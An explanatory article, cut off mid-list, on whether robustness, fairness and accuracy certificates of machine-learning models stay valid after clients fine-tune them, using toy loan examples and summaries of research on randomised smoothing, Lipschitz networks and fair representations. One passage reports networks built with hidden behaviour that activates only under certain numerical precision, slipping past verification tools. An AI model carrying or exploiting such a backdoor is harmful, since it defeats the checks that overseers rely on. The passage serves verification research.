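# Do the Certified Properties of an AI Model Survive Fine-Tuning by Clients?

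## What does a certificate say about a model, and what does fine-tuning change?

A machine learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets by fitting the function to data. For some models, a developer can establish by proof or careful measurement that the trained function has a specific property, such as that small changes to an input never change its decision, or that it is right at least 85% of the time. A certificate is a statement that a particular model has such a property, together with the proof or measurements that support it.

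A company that buys or downloads a model often fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the company's own data. This changes some or all of the weights, but the certificate covered only the old ones. Whether it is still relevant to the new weights depends on how the certifier arrived at it and on what the company changed. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) observe in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that, without guarantees in advance, an updated model must be completely re-evaluated before safety-critical use, and that this often requires too much computation, takes too long, or needs training data that is unavailable.

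The provider trains the original model and obtains the certificate, and the client adapts the model and uses it. The certifier, which issues the certificate, may be an outside body, or the provider itself if the certificate is a proof that others can re-run.

In an invented example, a provider trains a model to decide on loan applications, using data on applicants from a whole country, and sells it with a certificate to a regional lender. The lender's applicants are younger and have shorter credit histories than those in the provider's data, so the lender fine-tunes the model on its own past loans and then deploys it.

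### Robustness, fairness and accuracy

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition of robustness to small input changes: a model F is ε-locally robust at an input x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. For example, a small error in an applicant's stated income should not change the decision.

For example, a toy loan model might compute the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, where x₁ is scaled income and x₂ is scaled length of credit history, and approve applicants whose score is positive. An applicant at (2, 1) scores 5. The nearest point where the score is zero is at distance 5/√(3² + 4²) = 1, so no change smaller than 1 can turn this approval into a refusal. That distance is the applicant's certified radius. Large neural networks have no such formula. Deciding exactly whether a change of a given size can flip a network's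 decision is NP-complete, so in practice the work can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Most tools instead compute a provable lower limit on the radius.

Fairness has many definitions, and a common one compares approval rates between groups. If the model approves 60% of the men who apply and 57% of the women, the demographic parity gap is 3 percentage points. Performance for the loan model could be the share of applicants for whom it correctly predicts repayment or default.

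Local robustness is a property of the model at one input, while accuracy and parity gaps are defined only over a population. Much of what happens to certificates after fine-tuning follows from this difference.

### The parts of a certificate

Outside machine learning, certification has a settled form. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a property, a target that is supposed to have the property, and a procedure for collecting evidence. A certification authority writes the specification and an accredited laboratory carries it out.

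Anisetti and colleagues argue that certification for machine learning has to cover the training data and the training process as well as the model. They try this on a malware detector meant to withstand disguised malware. The training data passed, because a search found no poisoned samples. The training process failed, because it used neither of the two hardening techniques that the specification required. The model also failed, because it caught none of the disguised samples and the specification required more than 95%. A client who fine-tunes a model changes all three, by adding new data, running a new training process and producing a new model. Anisetti and colleagues therefore want certification to follow a model's changes over its whole life.

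For working out what survives, five parts are more convenient than three.

| Part | In the loan model's certificate | What the lender does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact file that the provider released | Changes some or all of them |
| Property | No input change up to 0.5 flips the decision; parity gap at most 3 points; accuracy at least 85% | Nothing, unless the model is to predict something new |
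| Inputs or population | 1,000 listed applicants for robustness; the provider's national applicants for fairness and accuracy | Brings different applicants |
| Confidence | Certainty for robustness, 95% for the rest | Has none for the new model until somebody computes it |
| Method | A verification tool; measurement on 10,000 held-out applicants | Can repeat it, given the tool and suitable data |

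*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the field's annual tool contest uses one standard file format for the network and another for the specification, so the weights and the property are stored separately. Changing even one number in the network file creates a new verification problem.

A certificate may not cover a model that a client runs on different hardware, even if the weights are unchanged. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out that verification tools analyse a theoretical network computed with exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds at every step. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. They built networks with hidden behaviour that switches on only under a particular precision or order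 of operations, and none of the verifiers they tested accounted for it. These were deliberate attacks, and an honest provider's model will usually differ from its theoretical version by only tiny amounts.

### Proofs, statistical bounds and certification marks

A mathematical proof covers every case in its scope. Mangal and colleagues call a certifier sound if it never declares a model robust at an input where it is not. A sound certifier may fail to confirm real robustness, but its confirmations hold against all changes within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Testing a model against a fixed list of known attacks can show that it is fragile, but the share of inputs that withstand those attacks is only an upper limit on the share at which the model is robust.

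Some certificates hold only with high probability. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) distinguishes network verification, which yields a deterministic certificate, from randomised smoothing, which uses many noisy copies of the input and yields a probabilistic one.

A certificate also depends on chance when the certifier tests a sample and makes a claim about a population. Suppose the provider tests the loan model on n applicants drawn independently from its national population. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower bound on the true accuracy, equal to the measured accuracy minus √(ln(1/α)/2n), which holds with probability at least 1 − α. With 10,000 applicants and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so a measured 87% supports a certificate of "at least 85%". With 1,000 applicants, the margin is 3.9 points, and a measured 87% doesn't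 support that certificate. The certifier can use the same inequality to estimate a lower bound on the share of the population's inputs that have a robustness proof, given the share in the test set. But the inequality applies only if the sample comes from the population that the claim is about and the weights stay fixed.

A certification mark differs from a theorem or an error bound. *Conformity assessment*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. The mark's value therefore depends on those requirements. For example, the CertifAIEd programme of IEEE, the engineers' association, assesses a product against ethical criteria and awards a mark if the product meets them.

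Other marks apply to an organisation rather than a model. ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Anthropic (2025) announced that the audit firm Schellman had certified its management system under this standard. Fine-tuning by a client cannot invalidate such a certificate, because it never covered any weights, but the certificate also gives no assurance about the client's model.

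### What fine-tuning does to the weights

All fine-tuning continues training the provider's weights on new data, but methods differ in which weights they allow to change. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, write the weights as θ = (θ_F, θ_L), where θ_F is frozen and θ_L is learnable.

The most limited form of fine-tuning trains only the head, the last part of the model, which turns an internal representation of the application into a decision. The encoder, which produces that representation, does not change. Any fact about the encoder alone therefore still holds, such as a proven limit on how much the representation can change when the input changes slightly. But the decision also depends on the head, so any guarantee about the decision has to be proved again for the new head.

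LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes weights deeper in the model while training few parameters. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ of size d_out × d_in and trains two thin matrices, A of size d_out × r and B of size r × d_in, whose scaled product is added to W₀. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) explains that this cuts the number of trainable parameters from d_out × d_in to r(d_out + d_in). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, the number falls from 16.8 million to 65,536.

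Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it produces a different kind of change from LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites measurements on the language model Llama-2-7B in which capturing 90% of the variance in the weight changes from full fine-tuning required 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), language models tuned to follow instructions stay closer to the original model's outputs when tuned with LoRA than when fully tuned.

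Training only a few weights does not guarantee that the certificate stays mostly intact. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) writes the change in each block of weights as Δ = W* − W₀ and distinguishes changes that are small in total size, changes of low rank, and changes that touch few entries. These are separate limits, because a change of rank one or a change to a single entry can be arbitrarily large.

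Retraining a small number of weights can greatly change how a model reaches its answers. Kim and colleagues retrained 8,320 weights, or 0.016% of the total, in TabPFN-3, a pretrained model for tables of data. TabPFN-3 classifies a new case by weighing labelled examples against it. In a simulation with two large groups and two small ones, the retraining raised the median weight on examples from a case's own group from 0.23 to 0.56 for the small groups, and lowered it from 0.97 to 0.64 for the large ones. The change was deliberate and improved the model.

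An even smaller change can shrink the certified radius in the toy loan model. Suppose the lender has had more defaults than the provider, and fine-tuning moves only the constant, from −5 to −9. The applicant at (2, 1) still gets the loan, with a score of 1, so an accuracy test on this applicant would not detect the change, even though the certified radius has dropped from 1 to 0.2.

### Changed weights and changed data

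The lender has changed two things at once, the weights and the applicants, and either change alone is enough to make a certificate inapplicable.

The simpler case is when fine-tuning changes the weights but the applicants stay the same. The old proof is still correct for the old model, but it doesn't establish whether the property still holds for the new one.

When the weights stay the same but the applicants change, the problem is easy to miss because nobody has touched the model. Suppose the model is right for 90% of applicants with long credit histories and 60% of those with short ones. If nine in ten of the provider's applicants have long histories, overall accuracy is 87%. If only four in ten of the lender's applicants do, it is 72%, well below the "at least 85%" that the certificate still correctly states for the provider's applicants.

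Real loan data show drops of this size. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, trained models on home-equity borrowers whose outside risk estimate was above 63 (a higher number means a safer borrower) and then tested them on borrowers below that threshold. Accuracy was 22.58 percentage points lower on the riskier borrowers than on unseen borrowers from the safer group. The paper distinguishes covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes; label shift, where the share of each outcome changes; and concept shift, where the same input comes to predict a different outcome. For the lender, these would be, respectively, younger applicants, more defaults overall, and a short credit history that no longer signals the risk it used to. The paper adds that in practice the three nearly always occur together in unknown proportions.

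Newer models also have this problem. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine pretrained table models, without fine-tuning them, on three of the same datasets, including the home-equity loans, and found drops of 0.003 to 0.060 in ROC-AUC. These can't be compared with the 22.58-point drop in accuracy, because ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks good borrowers above bad ones, regardless of the cut-off or how many bad ones there are. Accuracy depends on the cut-off, which a lender has to set.

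Fairness certificates are exposed to the same problem. *FairSense* (2025) describes a lending system that satisfies demographic parity at launch but then drifts away from it, because defaults lower people's credit scores, which feed into the next round of decisions. If the lender also retrains the model every year, changes in the population and changes in the model act together. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) handles this by checking whether each significant loss of fairness came from the population or the model.

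By contrast, a robustness proof at a listed input is about the function near that input, so it stays true as long as the weights are unchanged, whoever applies for loans. The lender's applicants are other inputs, for which no proof exists yet, and a tool may be able to certify a larger or smaller share of them than the provider's figure.

### One set of weights, a region, or any weights

Whether a guarantee survives a change of weights depends on how many weight settings it covers. Most certificates cover only one. The radius of 1 for the applicant at (2, 1) was calculated from the numbers 3, 4 and −5, so it is no longer guaranteed if any of them changes. Ordinary verification of a neural network and measured accuracy also apply to only one setting of the weights.

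A guarantee can also cover a region of weights. Take the weaker claim that the same applicant gets approval for every input change up to 0.5. With 3 and 4 held fixed, this is true for any constant above −7.5. The provider could publish that limit, and a client could then fine-tune the constant freely and check the result at a glance: −6 keeps the guarantee, −9 loses it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give the general definition. Let φ be a penalty for bad behaviour, such as one for each wrong answer and zero for each right one, and let P be the distribution of the original task. A locally invariant domain is a connected set T of weight settings, containing the original weights θ, such that

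E_P[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

If the original model qualifies, so does the set that contains only θ. That set just gives the one-setting certificate again, which is useless to a client who wants to change θ, so the aim is to find a large T.

The broadest guarantees hold for every possible setting of the weights. If the toy model's income weight is written as eᵃ and training adjusts a, the weight is always positive, so raising an applicant's income can never lower the score. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) proves a similar result for a special kind of network layer. The layer stays monotone at every parameter setting, so no choice of optimiser, training objective or dataset can break the guarantee, though it ends if the client replaces the layer. Few properties can hold this broadly. Accuracy cannot, because any model flexible enough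 to be worth fine-tuning has some setting of the weights that rejects every applicant.

A certificate that covers more weights still applies only to the provider's population, P, because the definition of a locally invariant domain averages over P. If the lender's fine-tuned weights stay inside T, the lender knows that its model would still be right at least 85% of the time on the provider's national applicants, most of whom it will never see. The definition deliberately leaves out how the model does on the lender's own applicants, since the provider cannot know what data a client will bring.

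## Does certified robustness survive fine-tuning?

A robustness proof still holds when the model scores new applicants, but fine-tuning can invalidate it by changing the weights. The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier such as the toy loan model, which decides by the sign of a score w·x + b. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the certified radius of such a classifier as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w.

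Suppose a loan model has b = 0 and inputs scaled so that zero is the average. An applicant at (2, −1) has an above-average income and a shorter-than-average credit history. With w = (3, 4), the score is 6 − 4 = 2, the length of w is 5, and the certified radius is 0.40. Fine-tuning then moves w to (3, 5). The score falls to 1, the length rises to 5.83, and the radius drops to about 0.17. The decision is unchanged, so an accuracy test again does not detect the drop, but the old certificate is now false. A change of 0.2, to (1.9, −1.17), now turns the approval into a refusal, which it would not have done under the old weights.

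Fine-tuning can also enlarge the radius. If w had moved to (3, 3) instead, the radius would have grown to 0.71, and the old certificate would still have been true but would have given a radius lower than the actual one. The lender cannot tell whether the radius has grown or shrunk without recalculating it.

Recomputing the certificate after fine-tuning takes one line of arithmetic for a linear model. For a neural network, the client can run a verification tool again, but Mangal and colleagues reported in 2023 that the best tools could need as much as five minutes per input to settle up to 80% of cases on a small network. Reusing parts of the old proof can save some of this work, and a provider can sometimes certify a region of weights in advance. Randomised smoothing and networks with a built-in limit on their sensitivity do not need a verification tool.

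### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. At a given input, g returns the class that f gives most often to noisy copies of that input, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Certifying g's answer takes four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, and note which class f gives most often.
2. Draw a much larger fresh batch, typically 10,000 or 100,000, and count how often f gives that class.
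3. From the count, compute p, a lower confidence bound on the class's true share of the noisy votes. With the usual setting, p is too high at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If p is above one half, certify the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16.

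The formula comes from a worst case. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter considered all the classifiers that give a class to a share p of the noisy copies around x. When x moves by a distance d, the class loses the most votes under a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the move, and its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, a move of 0.5 reduces the share to 91% at worst, and the class keeps its majority for every move shorter than 1.16.

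Because this covers the worst possible classifier, the theorem holds for any f, whatever its size or weights. It therefore still applies after fine-tuning, and a client can always try to compute a new certificate. Fine-tuning can change p, however. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the radius falls from about 1.16 to 0.42. The same class still wins the vote, so accuracy again looks unchanged. If p falls to one half or below, the client gets no certificate.

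The radius also depends on how many copies the certifier draws. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same class, p reaches about 0.9993, which caps the radius at 1.60 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies the cap is 1.91. A client who draws fewer copies than the provider did may therefore get smaller radii from an identical model, and should match the provider's sample size before attributing the drop to fine-tuning.

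The certificate applies to g, so the client has to deploy the majority vote. A client who downloads the weights and runs f once on each clean input has no certificate, even without fine-tuning. The vote takes a lot of computation. According to Mangal and colleagues, researchers typically save time by certifying only 1% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The runs are independent, though, so a client with many processors can do them in parallel.

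### Fine-tuning on clean and noisy images

Researchers usually report certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at 3.0. For scale, a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 levels of brightness, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

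A network trained only on clean images usually misclassifies noisy ones, so its vote shares are low and its certificates small or absent. Whether robustness survives fine-tuning therefore depends on the noise used in both pre-training and fine-tuning. In *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested combinations of the two. They pre-trained a 152-layer image network on ImageNet, gave it a new head, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Some runs used clean images, some used noise with σ = 0.25, and some pre-training runs mixed clean images with several levels of noise. The table gives accuracy on clean images and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25.

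| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Whole network fine-tuned | Only the head fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 97.8% / 10.1% | 94.3% / 10.1% |
| Noisy | Clean | 94.4% / 21.6% | 84.8% / 65.9% |
| Noisy | Noisy | 83.1% / 72.6% | 77.9% / 72.6% |
| Mixed | Clean | 98.0% / 71.4% | 96.0% / 67.3% |

With ten categories, 10.1% is no better than guessing. The second row is the worrying one for a provider. There, the provider trained a network to withstand noise, the client fine-tuned all of it on clean images, and certified accuracy ended at 21.6%. Fine-tuning on noisy images would have given 72.6%. Yet the client's model is 11 points more accurate on clean images than the one fine-tuned on noisy images, so a client who measured only clean accuracy would choose the model that had lost its robustness.

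Freezing the encoder prevents most of the loss of robustness but lowers clean accuracy by about 10 points. Pre-training on a mix of clean and noisy images avoids this trade-off, and fine-tuning the whole network then works better than fine-tuning only the head. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the pre-training and fine-tuning data: a network pre-trained on the mix needs only small adjustments to fit new clean images, whereas one pre-trained only on noisy images needs large adjustments, which overwrite its tolerance of noise.

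The choice of normalisation method can undo all this. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using their average and spread across a batch of training images. These batches include noisy images during mixed pre-training but not during clean fine-tuning, so the same clean photograph produces different internal signals in the two stages. Certified accuracy after clean fine-tuning was 12.3% with batch normalisation and 71.4% with layer normalisation, which rescales each image separately. Clean accuracy was about 98% in both cases.

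After fine-tuning, these networks still tended to give consistent predictions under noise, but they kept no certificates from pre-training because ImageNet's categories differ from CIFAR-10's. Qiu and colleagues computed every certificate afresh from 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

If the provider did not train the model on noisy images, the client can do so during fine-tuning. In *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, Fu and Wang (2024) took an image model with 86.6 million weights, trained on clean images, and fine-tuned it on noisy ones using several parameter-efficient methods, including a LoRA adapter with only 81,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, the adapter did better than retraining the whole model. A single run on noisy copies of the client's own images did about as well as adapting the model first to the task and then to the noise, so a client already planning to fine-tune needs little extra training.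 For models that the client can query but not download, Fu and Wang trained a small network that adds a learned pattern to each image before the query.

Their headline result, a certified accuracy of over 98% on CIFAR-10, needs caution. The comparison lists their own figures by noise level and rivals' figures at fixed radii, but a noise level of 0.25 is not equivalent to a radius of 0.25. Some of the certified figures also exceed the clean accuracy listed for the same model, so the two columns cannot both describe one classifier in the usual sense. The largest gap is in an ImageNet entry that lists 61% certified accuracy and 3.9% clean accuracy. The experiments support the claim that a small adapter can teach a model to cope with noise, but they do not support a 20-point lead over other methods.

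In another approach, the client puts a denoiser, usually an image-generating diffusion model, in front of the classifier and takes the vote over the denoised copies. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and classifier together are another f. But denoised images differ from the clean ones the classifier was trained on, and the denoiser sometimes turns a heavily noisy picture of one thing into a clear picture of something else. Fine-tuning the classifier on such a picture under its original label teaches it to misclassify what the picture now shows.

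Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, deal with this by filtering the training images. At each training step, they make several denoised copies of an image and train only on those the current classifier labels correctly. If it gets them all wrong, they keep the copy with the highest score for the correct class. They add harder, deliberately misleading copies only for images whose denoised copies are all classified correctly. Removing this restriction in a test on CIFAR-10 with heavy noise cut clean accuracy from 48.1% to 11.2%.

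With LoRA training about 1% of the classifier's weights, certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2.0 was 39.4%. An earlier denoising method, whose classifier was larger but not fine-tuned, reached 29.5%. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy was 39.9%, against 35.5% for a version of the earlier method that did fine-tune. The filter lowered clean accuracy in the heavy-noise test. Plain fine-tuning on all the denoised images reached 54.4%, 6 points more than the filtered method, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 was 4 points lower.

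A newer method fine-tunes the classifier on the hardest cases instead of filtering them out. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for the noise that most misleads the classifier after denoising, then fine-tune on the resulting images. On ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, certified accuracy was 40% without fine-tuning, 49% with ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images and 56% with their method. They ran certification on only 100 ImageNet images, so the gain from 49% to 56% is seven images. On 500 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.0, the corresponding figures were 23.0%, 42.8% and 46.6%, so most of the gain there came from ordinary fine-tuning.

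A client who wants to replace the certified network can use it as a teacher for a new one. In *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) train a new network to match the old one's outputs on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, this method was on average eight times faster than training for certified robustness from scratch, and the certified radii were similar or slightly larger. Robustness stayed high when they repeated the transfer three times in a row. Both networks were trained on the same images, so the result applies to a change of architecture but not to a client's new data.

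These methods divide the work differently, but with all of them the client still has to certify the new model and take a vote at every decision.

| Method | Provider's part | Client's training | Extra cost at each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Pre-train on mixed noise, without batch normalisation | Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images | None beyond the vote |
| Fu and Wang | Release the weights or answer queries | A small adapter or learned pattern, on noisy images | None beyond the vote, apart from the small pattern network for a query-only model |
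| Jang and colleagues | Release the weights | 0.9 million LoRA weights, on filtered denoised images | A denoiser with 552 million weights, for every noisy copy |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Release the weights | The classifier, on the hardest denoised images | The same denoiser, for every noisy copy |
| Vaishnavi and colleagues | Release a certified model for the same task | A whole new network, on noisy images | None beyond the vote |

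Mixed-noise pre-training is the most convenient option for a client with ordinary data and no expertise in robustness, but only the provider can do it. A client who must start from a normally trained model can choose between an adapter, which takes little compute to run, and a denoiser, which did better on large photographs in Fu and Wang's own tests.

### Networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity

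A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn this limit into a certificate. A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score, and the margin is the gap between the top two scores. If the scores together are L-Lipschitz, no change to the input smaller than margin/(L√2), the certified radius, can alter the decision. With L = 1 and top scores of 2.1 and 0.7, the certified radius is 1.4/√2, or 0.99. The calculation needs one run of the network, while smoothing needs thousands.

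Most standard networks have such a limit. It is at most the product of the limits for the network's layers, but in an ordinarily trained network that product is usually so large that the certified radius is close to zero. Designers therefore build networks in which each layer has a limit of 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the limit is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector, so a limit of 1 means that W never makes a vector longer. There are three ways to ensure this, and fine-tuning by a client affects each one differently.

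The oldest method adds to the training objective a penalty that grows as W moves away from the matrices that preserve length. Training balances this penalty against the main objective, so W ends up near those matrices but not necessarily among them. The limit is therefore only approximate even in the provider's model, and if a client fine-tunes without the penalty, nothing keeps W near those matrices.

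A stricter way is to compute W from other numbers, θ, by a formula that cannot produce a stretching matrix. One such formula is W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp is the matrix exponential. In two dimensions it gives a rotation whose angle depends on θ. Training can change the angle to any value, but no rotation stretches anything, just as writing the income weight as eᵃ kept it positive for every a. The limit therefore survives any fine-tuning of θ, with any data and any standard optimiser.

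The guarantee does not survive if the client fine-tunes W directly, which can happen by accident. To make the network faster to run, a provider can compute W once and store it in place of θ. A client who receives only the stored matrices may mistake them for ordinary weights, and an ordinary training step will usually break the limit. LoRA can also break the limit, because it adds a matrix to W. If the added matrix in each of ten layers can produce an output up to 0.1 times the length of its input, the bound on the network's sensitivity rises from 1 to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and the certified radius for the same margin shrinks by that factor. The client can still compute a valid certificate, but must use the new bound.

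The third way leaves W as an ordinary matrix but trains it with a special optimiser that moves only within the set of matrices that preserve length. *LipNeXt* (2026) used this method to scale such networks to billions of weights and set new records for this type of certificate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A client who wants to keep the limit must also fine-tune with this kind of optimiser. Brau and colleagues point out that a single ordinary gradient step takes W outside that set, and the whole network then loses its limit of 1.

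Fine-tuning can change the radius even when the limit is kept, because it also changes the margin. In the linear example, the length of w rose from 5 to 5.83. Scaling w back to length 5 would scale the score down too, so the radius would still be 0.17. A built-in limit makes the new radius quick to compute but does not stop it from shrinking. Training with an ordinary objective can leave margins so small that every certificate is correct but useless in practice, so the client also needs an objective that rewards large margins. A new head must also respect the limit, since the certificate depends on the final scores.

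Few of the models that clients fine-tune most often can have this kind of certificate. Language models and many recent image models are transformers, networks built on an operation called attention. Attention multiplies parts of the input by one another, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the input grows. Researchers have built replacements with limited sensitivity, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of older image networks. Smoothing is more practical for transformers.

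### Are robustness certificates worth having?

A client can thus usually obtain a fresh certificate, though doing so takes some resources. But Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that people expect far more of these certificates than they provide.

Their main objection is that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different decision, whether or not the current decision is right. A classifier that gives every input the same class has a certificate everywhere, and a manipulated input can have one too. In the linear model with w = (3, 4), an applicant at (0, −0.5) scores −2 and is refused with a certified radius of 0.40. If this applicant falsifies the application by a distance of 0.8, to (0.48, 0.14), the score rises to 2 and the applicant is approved with a certified radius of 0.40, the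 same as an honest applicant at (2, −1).

Mangal and colleagues address this problem for attackers who can change an input by no more than ε. If the model is certifiably robust within ε of the input it receives, it makes the same decision as it would have made on the original input. A lender that expects falsification of up to 0.8 could refuse to decide automatically whenever the certified radius is smaller than 0.8. This would stop the false application, but it would also send the honest applicant to a human reviewer. The lender would also need to know ε, and Cullen and colleagues doubt that real attackers keep to such limits.

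Attackers may also measure distance differently. A certificate in Euclidean distance guarantees little against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so if all of them change equally, a Euclidean radius of 1.0 covers changes of only up to 1/√150,528 per number, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps. The usual certificates don't cover small rotations either. Mangal and colleagues reply that robustness to small numerical changes is a minimum requirement, and that researchers have extended the same methods to rotations by limiting the angle.

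Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can look up certified radii learns where not to search, which makes attacks easier to find. They recommend showing the radii only to people with trusted access. They worry more that a certificate may lead an organisation to neglect its other defences, a result they call security theatre. They think presenting a partial improvement as a guarantee cancels much of its benefit, though they acknowledge the opposing view that it is still an improvement.

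The best argument for certifying is that attacks keep improving, while certified accuracy at ε is a lower bound on accuracy under every attack within ε. Mangal and colleagues prove this, assuming that inputs with different correct answers are at least 2ε apart. Measurements agree with the theory, including those in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, which presents a system that uses a language model to detect malicious network traffic.

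In that 2026 paper, the share of correctly classified inputs that withstood the attacks was higher than the certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because the two figures have different denominators. Also, withstanding a fixed set of attacks does not prove that a certificate holds.

Both sides' arguments matter more after fine-tuning. Mangal and colleagues think certification is most useful when the model is trained for it, because certifying an ordinarily trained model afterwards is slow and gives weaker results. A client who fine-tunes in the usual way and then seeks a certificate faces both problems. A lender that quotes the provider's certified accuracy for its own fine-tuned model has no guaranteed minimum accuracy under attack, and is relying on the kind of false assurance that Cullen and colleagues describe. To get a valid guarantee,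 the lender has to certify the new weights on a sample of its own applicants.

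## Does certified fairness survive fine-tuning?

A fairness certificate can stop holding when the applicants change, even if the model's weights stay the same. However, a provider can sometimes guarantee in advance that no model a client builds will have a parity gap above a stated limit. This guarantee holds only if clients keep the encoder fixed and train only the head.

### Parity, equalised odds and individual fairness

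The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' approval rates, regardless of who would repay. Equalised odds requires the two groups to have equal approval rates among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default.

These two definitions can conflict. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women would repay. A model that approves exactly those people satisfies equalised odds, but its parity gap is 20 points. A lender could close the gap by approving 70 of each, refusing 10 men who would repay and accepting 10 women who would default. Among people who would repay, it would then approve 87.5% of men and 100% of women, a gap of 12.5 points. Among those who would default, it would approve 0% of men and 25% of women, a gap of 25 points. Some researchers average these two gaps, which gives 18.75 points, and others add them, which gives 37.5, so equalised odds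 figures from different papers may not be comparable.

The model is individually fair to an applicant if it makes the same decision for everyone similar to that applicant. A regulator defines which applicants count as similar. For example, two applicants might count as similar if their incomes differ by no more than a set amount and they match on everything else except race.

### A limit that holds for every head

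Suppose the provider runs each loan application through its encoder and gives the lender only the representation. The lender trains a head on these representations and its own repayment records. The lender may ignore fairness, or even try to discriminate, so the provider needs a limit on the parity gap that holds for every head the lender could train.

The limit comes from treating the head as a guesser of group membership. Take any head g, with approval rates a₀ for group 0 and a₁ for group 1, and guess "group 1" for everyone it approves and "group 0" for everyone it refuses. The guess is right for a share 1 − a₀ of group 0 and a share a₁ of group 1. Balanced accuracy, or BA, is the average of these two shares, so both groups count equally whatever their size:

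BA(g) = ½(1 − a₀ + a₁), and therefore a₁ − a₀ = 2·BA(g) − 1.

If a₀ is the larger rate, reversing the guess gives the same result for a₀ − a₁. Either way, the parity gap equals 2·BA − 1 for some guesser that sees only the representation. No such guesser can beat the best possible one, h*, so

parity gap of g ≤ 2·BA(h*) − 1.

The limit ranges from zero, when the representation contains no information about group and h* is right half the time, to 100 points, when the representation fully determines group. A lender can reach the limit by approving exactly the people whom h* assigns to group 1.

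Finding h* requires knowing how common each representation is in each group. A neural encoder gives almost every applicant a different representation, so nobody can estimate these frequencies from a sample without further assumptions. Some researchers have instead trained a second network to predict the group and used its accuracy as an estimate, but a more accurate network may exist, in which case the true limit is higher.

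*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) solves this by allowing the encoder only a finite number of outputs, called cells. In each cell, h* predicts the group that is more likely to land there, so BA(h*) is half the sum, over all cells, of the larger of the two groups' shares. Suppose group 0 falls into three cells in the proportions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and group 1 in the proportions (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The larger shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 1.1, so BA(h*) is 0.55 and no head can have a parity gap above 0.1, or 10 points.

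In practice, the provider has to estimate these shares. FARE does this in three steps, with a total chance of error of at most 5%:

1. Bound each group's share of the whole population.
2. In each cell, bound each group's share of the people who land there, using data that played no part in training the encoder.
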